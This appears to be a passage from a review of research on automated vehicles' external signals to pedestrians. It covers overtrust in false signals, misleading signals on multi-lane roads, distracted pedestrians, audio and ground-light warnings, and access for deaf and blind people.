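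People also say they want displays. In de Clercq and colleagues' trial, 23 of 28 ranked the car without one last. After a field trial of an automated shuttle by Forke and colleagues, 17 people called its signals necessary, 8 helpful and 5 unnecessary. Monzel and colleagues fitted front brake lights to 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months, which is much closer to daily use than an hour in a headset. The 197 staff they surveyed reported good experiences more often than bad ones. But these preferences don't show that people need the signals. Most of the people Cefkin and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of the light strip, although they had not noticed it.

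Displays can also show things other than the car's intentions. In a virtual-reality trial by Epke and colleagues, participants gestured that they wanted to cross, and the car displayed "I SEE YOU". They could then stop gesturing sooner, which is useful for someone trying to get the car's attention.

In an online study by Onkhar and colleagues, a driver's gaze had no effect while the car was far away, and people would not cross in front of a car that was driving off, even if its driver looked at them. Eye contact made them more willing to cross when the car was slowing down or waiting. This strengthens the case for a simple signal on an empty driverless taxi that is creeping or standing still.

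The final argument is that people misread motion too. de Winter and Dodou cite Habibovic and Davidsson, who analysed 56 European intersection crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. In 36 of them, the person had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for instance by assuming that the driver had seen them. The survey also cites similar findings on cyclists. Most researchers test signals that a car is yielding, but these would not prevent such crashes, because a car that correctly signals that it is yielding is going to stop anyway. A signal would instead have to warn people that a car is not going to stop, as the flashing light in Portugal and the "DON'T WALK" display did. Such a warning would help only if the car had detected the person, and slowing down would then usually protect them better.

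## Experiments with faulty signals and busy streets

As long as a signal is always correct, someone who trusts it blindly crosses as safely as someone who also watches the car. Blind trust becomes dangerous when the car doesn't do what its signal indicates, for example because the software has dropped its plan to stop, or when the message is true but misleads someone. A signal that a car is stopping for one person can lead another to step into its path, and a signal from a stopped car can lead someone to step in front of a vehicle in the next lane.

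### When the signal is false

Overtrust means relying on a signal more than its accuracy justifies. Researchers measure it by showing people a series of correct signals followed by a false one and recording who steps out.

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, gave 18 people 12 trials each in virtual reality. A car approached at 30 km/h, showing a green walking figure on its front if it was going to stop or a yellow hand if it was not. The display was always correct for nine participants, but the other nine saw a false one in trial 9, when the car either showed the green figure and drove on or showed the hand and stopped.

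All nine participants waited, including those in front of a car that had stopped. When the display and the car's motion disagreed, they followed whichever was more cautious. But only four or five of them saw the dangerous version, in which the display signalled that it was safe to cross while the car kept moving, so the trial is weak evidence that people resist false signals. Even if 40% of pedestrians would step out, there would be about a one in ten chance that nobody in a group that small would do so. Trust in the display fell sharply in trial 9 and recovered in trial 10. Afterwards, only two of the nine reported that the car had not behaved as they expected.

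In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test with 60 people aged 18 to 35, in a room-sized simulator where participants could walk freely and see their own bodies. In each trial, a car came round a blind bend at 48 km/h. A pulsing white light band on the car signalled that it was going to stop. The light came on one second before the car braked for half of the participants, and one second after for the other half. Some cars stopped without the light, and a third of the cars drove past with it off.

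By the end of trial 36, each person had seen 18 correct signals. In trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept its speed and arrived 2.8 seconds later. Crossing the 4.2 m road at normal walking pace takes about 3 seconds, so even someone who set off at once would not have reached the other side in time. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road as the car passed. Some were more than a metre into the road, and the simulated car hit them.

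In the earlier trials, cars drove past these people 636 times with the light off, and only four people were on the road. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers excluded seven participants who often walked out in front of cars that were not stopping, but it is still far too large for carelessness to explain.

After twelve correct trials, the light gave another false signal. This time five people were on the road, all from the group whose light normally came on after the car began braking. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected more overtrust in the group whose light came on one second before braking. They suggest that this group had learned from the first failure to use that second to check the car, but they want others to replicate the result.

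Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, compared 19 people aged 23 to 38 with 17 aged 65 to 77. The participants watched videos of a car approaching through a car park at 15 km/h and pressed a key when they would no longer cross. The car's external signal was correct in the first 18 trials and false in six of the next 18. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 4.8 before the trials to 5.3 after the correct signals and fell to 4.0 after the false ones.

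Older participants trusted the signal more throughout (an average of 5.2, against 4.3), and their opinion of its usefulness fell less after the failures. This is worrying because older people also take longer to get out of the way. But Hensch and colleagues collected ratings only after each block of 18 trials, so the older group may simply have remembered fewer of the failures.

| | Holländer and colleagues | Kaleefathullah and colleagues | Hensch and colleagues |
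|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw a false signal | 9 | 53 | 36 |
| Correct trials before the first false one | 8 | 36 | At least 18 |
| False trials | Trial 9 | Trials 37 and 50 | 6 of the last 18 |
| People who stepped out | None | 19, then 5 | Not reported |
| Trust afterwards | Recovered in the next trial | Recovered at once, but not fully in the early-signal group | Not measured |

The 36% is the best available estimate of how many people act on a false signal, but it could be too high or too low. Participants had read in the consent form that the light meant the car was yielding, so they relied on the researchers' word as well as their own experience. But a pedestrian in a city full of signalling cars would have seen thousands of correct signals instead of 18, and would often be thinking about something else.

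The figure also doesn't show how many people a real car would hit, because the simulated car never braked, whereas a real one should respond to someone who steps out. One second after the light came on, the car was still about 25 m away, and hard braking from 48 km/h takes about 14 m with a latency of 0.2 seconds. However, the signal and the braking may fail together. If a car with software as unstable as that in the Tempe crash signaled that it was yielding and then lost track of the pedestrian, both the message and the braking would be wrong.

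### A true message for the wrong person

A correct signal can mislead a pedestrian for whom the car is not stopping. Suppose Anna is waiting at a crossing and Ben is standing at the kerb 20 m before it. A car approaches at 50 km/h, brakes at 2.4 m/s² to stop 5 m short of Anna, and displays "Stopping". The message is true, but when the car reaches Ben it still has 15 m to go and is travelling at about 31 km/h. If Ben thinks the message is meant for him, he is in the same position as the participants in trial 37. Kaleefathullah and colleagues expect such "failures" to occur on real roads when a car stops for someone further along.

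*Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2023) reviewed 54 papers that discuss external signals among several road users. The most common concern, raised in 30 of them, was uncertainty about whom a message addresses. In an earlier experiment by Hensch and colleagues, most participants made the opposite mistake to Ben's. They noticed the car's light but did not assume it was for them, even though no other pedestrian was there.

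Only 16 of the 54 papers tested signals with more than one vehicle or pedestrian, and 11 of those included more than one pedestrian. All but two of the 16 used virtual reality, video or still images. Researchers' understanding of how several pedestrians interact with one car is therefore mostly theoretical.

### Conflicting messages in two lanes

The most detailed experiment with several vehicles is by Ye and colleagues, published in January 2026. They put 45 people aged 20 to 28 at the edge of a virtual four-lane road and tracked their eye movements. Automated cars drove in the two nearest lanes at 14.4 km/h, one every 4 seconds in each lane. In every trial, the cars in one lane yielded and those in the other did not. The cars in each lane had no display, an egocentric display ("Walk" or "Stop") or an allocentric display ("Braking" or "Driving"). Each person completed 18 trials, which covered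 the nine combinations of displays with either lane yielding.

The worst result came when only the cars in the far lane had displays and only those cars yielded. The following example of that situation assumes cars 4.5 m long, a lane 3.5 m wide and a walking speed of 1.4 m/s.

1. The pedestrian waits at the kerb. The cars in the near lane have no displays and are not going to stop.
2. In the far lane, a car slows down and displays "Walk". This is true of the far lane, and it is the only message in view.
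3. She looks more at the far lane and less at the near one.
4. A near-lane car passes. The front of the next one will arrive 2.9 seconds after the back of this one has gone, and she needs 2.5 seconds to cross the lane.
5. If she sets off half a second late because she was reading the message, the next car reaches her path before she has left it.

Ye and colleagues counted a person as misled if they looked at the cars that were not yielding and waited for less time than thresholds derived from similar trials in which the yielding cars had no display. In this scene, "Walk" misled 24 of the 45 people (53%) and "Braking" misled 5 (11%).

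These people were not necessarily hit, and a car at 14.4 km/h can stop within 2 m, compared with about 15 m at 50 km/h. But the measure does seem to reflect danger. In the researchers' statistical model, being misled multiplied the odds of a serious conflict in the near lane by about five. A conflict counted as serious if a car reached the crossing point less than 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian left it.

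The table gives the share of people misled for each combination. When a vehicle in the near lane yields, the hidden danger is traffic in the next lane, as in the earlier example of a taxi that stops and displays "Walk".

| Yielding car | Car that keeps going | Misled, far lane yields | Misled, near lane yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk" | No display | 53% | 42% |
| "Braking" | No display | 11% | 16% |
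| "Walk" | "Stop" | 47% | 4% |
| "Braking" | "Driving" | 7% | 29% |
| "Walk" | "Driving" | 9% | 4% |
| "Braking" | "Stop" | 11% | 31% |

"Walk" was clearly riskier when the other car had no display. When both cars had displays, the result depended on which lane yielded. With the near lane yielding, "Walk" misled only 4% of people, while "Braking" misled about 30%. Ye and colleagues suggest that a "Stop" in the far lane prevents confusion because people find instructions easier to interpret. But that does not explain why "Walk" on the far-lane car still misled 47% of people when the near-lane car displayed "Stop".

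The percentages also depend on the thresholds. When only the far lane had displays, people waited an average of 9.1 seconds with egocentric messages and 9.5 with allocentric ones. Those averages include trials in which the near lane yielded, but the small difference still makes it doubtful that "Walk" is five times as misleading as "Braking".

The sample was also narrow, since all but four participants were postgraduates, and the paper gives contradictory figures for how many of them worked in transport. The researchers had told everyone to pay attention to information displayed on the vehicles, which may have made the messages more distracting than they would be on a street.

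### Attention and workload

When only the near lane had displays, allocentric messages such as "Braking" took up 19% of the time people spent looking at those cars, and egocentric ones took up 14%. Far-lane cars drew 17% of attention when no car had a display, 27% when they had egocentric messages and 34% when they had allocentric ones. This fits the researchers' conclusion that allocentric messages are more distracting, since pedestrians have to work out what the message means for them.

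The pattern changed when both lanes had displays. When the near-lane messages were allocentric, egocentric messages in the far lane drew more attention (33%) than allocentric ones (27%). So a message may attract attention partly because it differs from the others.

The next table shows the average waiting time and the safety margin, which is the time between the pedestrian leaving the near lane's crossing point and the next car reaching it.

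| Near-lane display | Far-lane display | Wait before crossing | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.7 s | 2.6 s |
| Allocentric | None | 8.9 s | 1.7 s |
| Egocentric | None | 7.6 s | 1.8 s |
| None | Allocentric | 9.5 s | 2.0 s |
| None | Egocentric | 9.1 s | 2.0 s |
| Allocentric | Allocentric | 15.0 s | 1.6 s |
| Egocentric | Egocentric | 13.6 s | 1.9 s |
| Allocentric | Egocentric | 14.2 s | 1.2 s |
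| Egocentric | Allocentric | 13.4 s | 1.4 s |

Displays in one lane shortened the wait by two to four seconds, while displays in both lanes lengthened it by about two to three. In the researchers' model, displays in one lane also lowered people's ratings of their own workload by 17% to 36%, while displays in both raised them by 10% to 16%. A display that saves time in a test with one signalling car may therefore not do so on a street where every car has a display.

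Safety margins were shorter with every combination of displays than with none, and the longer waits did not restore them. This is a warning sign but not proof of danger, because half of the near-lane cars were yielding, and a short margin matters less when the car is stopping. Looking at the near-lane cars for longer was associated with a lower risk of serious conflict, so extra effort may be useful if people focus it on the car that could hit them.

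More signals can also slow people down. Tran and colleagues describe a test of an interface that combined street lights, a printed hand on the car and a smartphone alert. Participants found it confusing, and they took a long time because they waited for every part to give the go-ahead. Mental workload does not always interfere with understanding, though. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Weiss and colleagues in which a second task had no significant effect on how quickly or accurately people understood icons on a car.

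### Fleets in which only some cars signal

The scene that misled 53% of people is what a partly equipped fleet would produce. Let f be the share of cars with displays, spread evenly through traffic. When one car signals, the probability that the car beside it has no display is 1 − f. The share of all two-car encounters in which exactly one has a display is

2f(1 − f)

When 5% of cars have displays, a car that signals is next to one without a display 95% of the time, but these mixed pairs make up only about 10% of encounters. When 50% of cars have displays, mixed pairs make up half of encounters. So a given signal is most likely to mislead in the early years, when few cars have displays, but the total number of misleading encounters peaks when about half do.

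There is little direct evidence about mixed traffic. Only two of the experiments that Tran and colleagues list included ordinary cars, and only one of those took place on public roads. In the other, a virtual-reality study by Mahadevan and colleagues, people acted more cautiously near vehicles without an interface. This seems to contradict the results of Ye and colleagues, but both could be right. Pedestrians who are reading a message on one car may take longer to notice another car without a display, but be wary of it once they do. The trial by Sun and colleagues, which included a human-driven car, fits this explanation.

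### Possible remedies

**Displays can describe the car instead of instructing the pedestrian.** International guidance already moves away from instructions, and Tran and colleagues cite ISO/TR 23049, a 2018 technical report from the standards body ISO. The multi-lane results support this for the next few years, because most cars will have no display, and "Braking" misled far fewer people than "Walk" beside such cars. But describing the car did not improve the safety margin, and it does not protect pedestrians from false signals. The light band in the Leeds simulator also described the car, by signalling that it was yielding, and more than a third of people still acted on it when it was false.

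**Signalling only once stopping is certain.** Simply delaying the signal is not enough. The people in Leeds who were used to a late signal were just as likely to step out at the first failure, and were the only ones to do so at the second. The car should also check its own measured motion before showing that it is yielding. If v is its speed, a its measured deceleration and s the distance to the nearest pedestrian ahead, the signal should come on only when

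v²/2a < s

In trial 37 the car was not slowing, so this check would have kept the light off. The check would also help Ben if the car had detected him, because the car would pass him before displaying "Stopping". Anna would see the message about 2.3 seconds after braking began. She would lose much of the time that an early signal saves, but the car would still slow at the same rate and she could see it slowing. The check cannot guarantee that the car will keep braking, so the car must also turn the signal off at once if its plan changes.

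**A common standard.** Holländer and colleagues recommend a universal design language and training for pedestrians, and Ye and colleagues call for consistent signals across lanes. The margins were shortest when the two lanes used different kinds of message, which supports consistency. The misled rates don't support it, because "Walk" beside "Driving" misled few people in either lane. A stronger argument is that experiments have used flashing cyan in conflicting ways, and pedestrians can't learn a code from experience if it changes from one manufacturer to the next. But a familiar standard could also increase overtrust, so training should teach pedestrians that a signal may be false or meant for someone else, as Kaleefathullah and colleagues also recommend.

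None of these measures removes the danger from a second vehicle. Tran and colleagues describe a proposal for the car to change its message according to what surrounding traffic is doing. The safest version would withhold the signal while a vehicle in the next lane is approaching without slowing, or while the car cannot see that lane. The car should still stop for the pedestrian, who would then have to check the next lane herself before entering it. On busy roads the display would often stay off, so it would save pedestrians less time than experiments with a single car suggest.

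## Reaching pedestrians who are not looking

Clearer or more cautious displays help only pedestrians who look at the car. In the observations from Leeds, Munich and Athens, about one in nine did not. In a pilot test for a laboratory study, Larue, Watling and colleagues, in *Pedestrians distracted by their smartphone*, found that people looking down at a phone were very unlikely to notice floor lights more than 4 m away. If such pedestrians notice a car only at that distance, a car at 50 km/h would reach them in 0.3 seconds, too soon for its display to help.

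### How distraction changes crossing

The largest set of street observations comes from Changsha, China. Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Validity across four common street-crossing distraction indicators to predict pedestrian safety*, analysed video of 25,436 adults at 20 intersections. By their counts, 11% used a phone while crossing and 20% talked to another pedestrian. They then tested whether the length of a person's longest distraction helped to predict near-crashes, in which someone had to stop, run or change direction suddenly. Adding this length raised the AUC by 0.034 for conversation but only 0.005 for phone use. The results suggest that conversation deserves as much attention as phones, although they don't measure how much either one raises the risk. Ye and colleagues also cite research suggesting that social distractions may be the more dangerous kind.

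People walk more slowly while using a phone. Barkley and Lepp (2016), in *Cellular telephone use during free-living walking significantly reduces average walking speed*, timed 1,142 people on a 50 m campus walkway. Those without a phone took 35.3 seconds, those texting 37.9 and those on a call 39.3. At these speeds, someone on a call would need 0.3 seconds longer to cross a 3.5 m lane than someone without a phone.

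Experiments can isolate the effect of distraction because researchers assign the task. In *Improving the safety of distracted pedestrians with in-ground flashing lights*, Larue, Watling and colleagues (2021) had 34 people walk repeatedly over a railway crossing in New Zealand. Participants looked both ways on 80% of crossings without a task, 78% while listening for a word through earphones and 70% while watching for it on a phone. The listening task had no significant effect, but music may be more absorbing. The team cites an earlier virtual-reality experiment by Schwebel and colleagues in which both music and texting made people more likely to be hit.

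BMJ's *Findings show higher rates of ‘near misses’* (2020) summarises a meta-analysis in which phone calls and texting both increased collisions and near misses, mostly in simulated crossings. The researchers called for studies of how distracted walking affects real crash risk. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 study that associates all types of distraction with higher risk and more severe injuries. Official figures probably miss many cases, because police often cannot tell what a pedestrian was doing. Ning and colleagues report that US pedestrian deaths known to involve devices, conversation or eating rose from 97 in 2010 to 276 in 2019, only about 4% of pedestrian deaths that year.

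### Time to react and time to brake

In the laboratory, Larue and colleagues asked 24 people to press a button when lights began to flash on the floor or a wall. A task on a phone screen slowed their responses by 0.14 seconds and a listening task by 0.12. In all conditions, 90% of responses came within 1.5 seconds and 95% within 2, but a few took up to 5. The participants were expecting the lights. A surprised pedestrian would probably take longer, because they also have to work out where the danger is and stop walking.

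Suppose a car on a dry road sounds an alarm and commands hard braking at the same moment, with a latency of 0.2 seconds. The pedestrian is walking at 1.4 m/s and has not yet reacted.

| Time since the alarm | Speed of a car that was doing 30 km/h | Speed of a car that was doing 50 km/h | Distance the pedestrian has walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 21 km/h | 41 km/h | 0.7 m |
| 1.0 s | 7 km/h | 27 km/h | 1.4 m |
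| 1.5 s | Stopped | 13 km/h | 2.1 m |
| 2.0 s | Stopped | Stopped | 2.8 m |

On a city street, the car can lose most of its speed before many people have responded to a warning. A warning could help more on a fast road, because a car travelling at 80 km/h needs 3 seconds to stop.

### Horns, bells and speech

A horn can reach someone who is looking the other way, and the car does not need to locate that person exactly. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) suggests that sound may be useful when people cannot see well or have a lot to attend to. But most experiments use sound to announce that a car is yielding rather than to stop someone who is about to step into the road.

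A badly timed horn can also increase the danger. A person walking at 1.4 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and another half second to stop will travel about 2.5 m. If they are closer than that to the car's path, the horn may make them freeze in front of the car when they would otherwise have walked clear. If they are farther away, they may still be on the pavement, where most people will stop at the kerb anyway.

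Directional speakers would disturb fewer bystanders, but the car would have to aim the sound at a moving person, and headphones would muffle it. Street noise can also drown out a signal. *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) tested a bell and a spoken message in virtual reality, with street noise averaging 58 or 70 decibels. All 25 hearing participants could hear the speech at both noise levels, but four could hear the bell only at 58 decibels. Of all 36 participants, 15 found the bell's meaning unclear or did not associate it with traffic.

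The louder noise lowered people's trust and sense of safety. Neither the added sounds nor the noise level had a clear effect on when people stepped into the road. The car also had a text display and a light strip in every run, and participants were waiting for it to stop, so the trial cannot show whether sound would have alerted someone who was not watching.

### Lights on the ground

Lights work best close to the person's feet. In the laboratory, people responded 0.16 seconds faster to floor lights 1 m away than to lights on the wall, roughly enough to cancel the delay caused by distraction. In more than half of all detections, the person did not look directly at the lights.

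At the railway crossing, flashing lights in the ground raised the share of phone users who looked both ways from 70% to 77%. Larue and colleagues consider this close to the 80% for undistracted people. But phone users spent less time looking for trains with the lights (1.4 seconds) than without them (about 1.7). About 10% of their detections came only as they reached the track area. Participants had been told to call out when they saw the lights, so passers-by might notice them less often.

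These lights flashed whenever a pedestrian approached, whether or not a train was coming. They therefore served as a reminder to look, which people may learn to ignore if there is usually no train. Lights in the ground also help only where a city has installed them, which rules out most mid-block crossings.

A car could project a light wherever it is needed, but a pedestrian looking at a phone would not see a zebra crossing projected just in front of the bumper until the car was very close. The light would have to land 1 or 2 m from the person while the car still had room to stop. That requires accurate aim, and most projections are too faint in daylight. A narrow spotlight at night is more plausible.

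### Phone alerts and radio links

An alarm on a pedestrian's phone can interrupt the texting that is distracting them. *Warnings to texting pedestrians may not eliminate risks, but they can help* (2018) describes a simulator experiment by Rahimian and colleagues with 48 people. Some of those texting heard an alarm when they began to cross through a dangerously small gap in traffic. The alarms showed potential to improve decisions but had limited effect on people who had already started crossing. The researchers also saw signs that participants might come to rely on the alarm and pay less attention to traffic.

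The US Department of Transportation (2022) warns that people may not connect an early alert with the gap it refers to. It also recommends adjusting alerts to the user's abilities, because older participants set off later and crossed more slowly.

The StreetBit app reminds distracted users to look whenever they approach a Bluetooth beacon at an intersection, so it doesn't need to track cars. Schwebel and Hasan, in *Reducing distracted pedestrian behavior using Bluetooth beacon technology*, tested it on 385 people over ten weeks. Before statistical adjustment, distraction was similar with and without the alerts. Android users received a warning that blocked the screen, while iPhone users saw only a small banner. Many participants also watched their phones to check whether the app was working, which inflated the distraction figures. The trial therefore leaves the size of any benefit very uncertain.

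An alert about a particular car has to meet stricter technical requirements.

- **Position.** Satellite positioning in a city can be wrong by several metres, which is enough to place someone on the pavement in the road. *Improving Pedestrian Safety Using Ultra-Wideband Sensors* cites tests in which phones with short-range ultra-wideband radio measured distances to within 20 cm, but did not perform consistently across outdoor, laboratory and garage settings.
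- **Delay.** If a message takes half a second to arrive, a car at 50 km/h has moved 7 m and a walking pedestrian 0.7 m.
- **Adoption.** Both sides need the equipment. If 30% of pedestrians and 30% of cars have it, and the two are unrelated, the link covers only 9% of encounters.

False alarms can make people distrust all such alerts. A warning triggered by the crossing predictor in the earlier example would interrupt about eleven people unnecessarily for each one who was going to step out, and many would probably turn it off. Some doubt is useful, though, because it can make people more careful. When *Rethinking infrastructure design* compared a phone app with a flashing beacon at a crossing, some participants who were unsure about the app waited until the car had stopped. Of all participants, 69% chose the beacon as the safest option. In the parking-garage trial that Rouchitsas and Alm review,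 participants rated a design with phone vibration the least effective of four, and one with a speaker and lights on the street surface the most effective.

A radio link would be more useful if the phone alerted the car. The car could then slow for someone behind a van before its sensors detected them, and the pedestrian would not have to react. But phones in parked cars, buses and buildings would also transmit. In Santa Monica, most of the queued cars probably contained a phone, so those signals alone would not have shown that a child was getting out.

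### People who cannot see or hear the signal

Deaf pedestrians often look for eye contact with drivers and gesture to make them slow down, according to research cited in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026). They do not have that option when a driverless taxi is empty.

Xu and colleagues tested displays and speech in virtual reality with 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and 16 hearing people. Displays shortened the average time before people stepped into the road from 7.1 seconds to between 6.0 and 6.4. Speech did not significantly change that time, but it raised ratings of trust and safety. Only nine of the 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants said they could hear the speech, and none of the four sign-language users could reliably make out the words. The deaf or hard-of-hearing participants also looked at the car for longer than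 the hearing participants (5.0 seconds, against 3.3), but they were on average 20 years older, which may explain part of the difference.

In the background-noise trial, three participants' hearing aids filtered out the bell as if it were street noise, so hearing aids do not ensure that a pedestrian hears a signal. English text can also exclude some sign-language users, because English is not their preferred language. Symbols avoid the language barrier, but 14 of the 32 participants in the display trial found the standing and walking figures unclear.

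For blind people, sound matters more than a display, which they cannot see. Xu and colleagues cite a workshop in which people with little or no sight preferred speech to other sounds, and a follow-up experiment in which longer messages reduced mental effort. But a blind pedestrian who hears "I'm stopped" cannot look for a second car in the next lane, and the message may mask the sound of that car's tyres. The wording should therefore make clear which car it refers to. Giving the same message by display and by speech would serve more people than either alone, although spoken messages from several cars at one crossing could drown each other out.

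### Driving near a distracted pedestrian

An automated driving system should plan as if a distracted pedestrian will not react to it at all. It may recognise a phone in someone's hand, but conversation, headphones under a hat and deafness are much harder to detect. Distraction can also change during a crossing. *Prevalence and dynamics of distracted pedestrian behaviour at railway level crossings* (Larue and Watling, 2022) reports that some people stopped their distracting activity on reaching the crossing, while others became more distracted once they were on it. It is therefore safer to expect no reaction from anyone heading for the road until they visibly slow down or stop. A lowered head should not reduce the estimated probability of crossing, even though looking at the road helps predict crossing.

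Suppose a woman reading her phone is 4 m from a car's path and walking towards it at 1.25 m/s. She will reach it in 3.2 seconds, at the same time as the car, which is now 44 m away and travelling at 50 km/h. If the car brakes at once, it can stop short of her path by decelerating at a gentle 2.3 m/s². If it first sounds its horn and waits 1.5 seconds for a response, it will have to decelerate at 4.6 m/s², which is nearly all the braking available on a wet road.

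The car should therefore slow first. If she keeps walking, a short honk may help during the next second or so, while she still has room to stop. After that, the car should rely on its brakes. Honking is also reasonable when someone is standing in the lane with their back to a car that has slowed or stopped. If the person does not respond, the car should keep waiting, because they may be unable to hear the horn.
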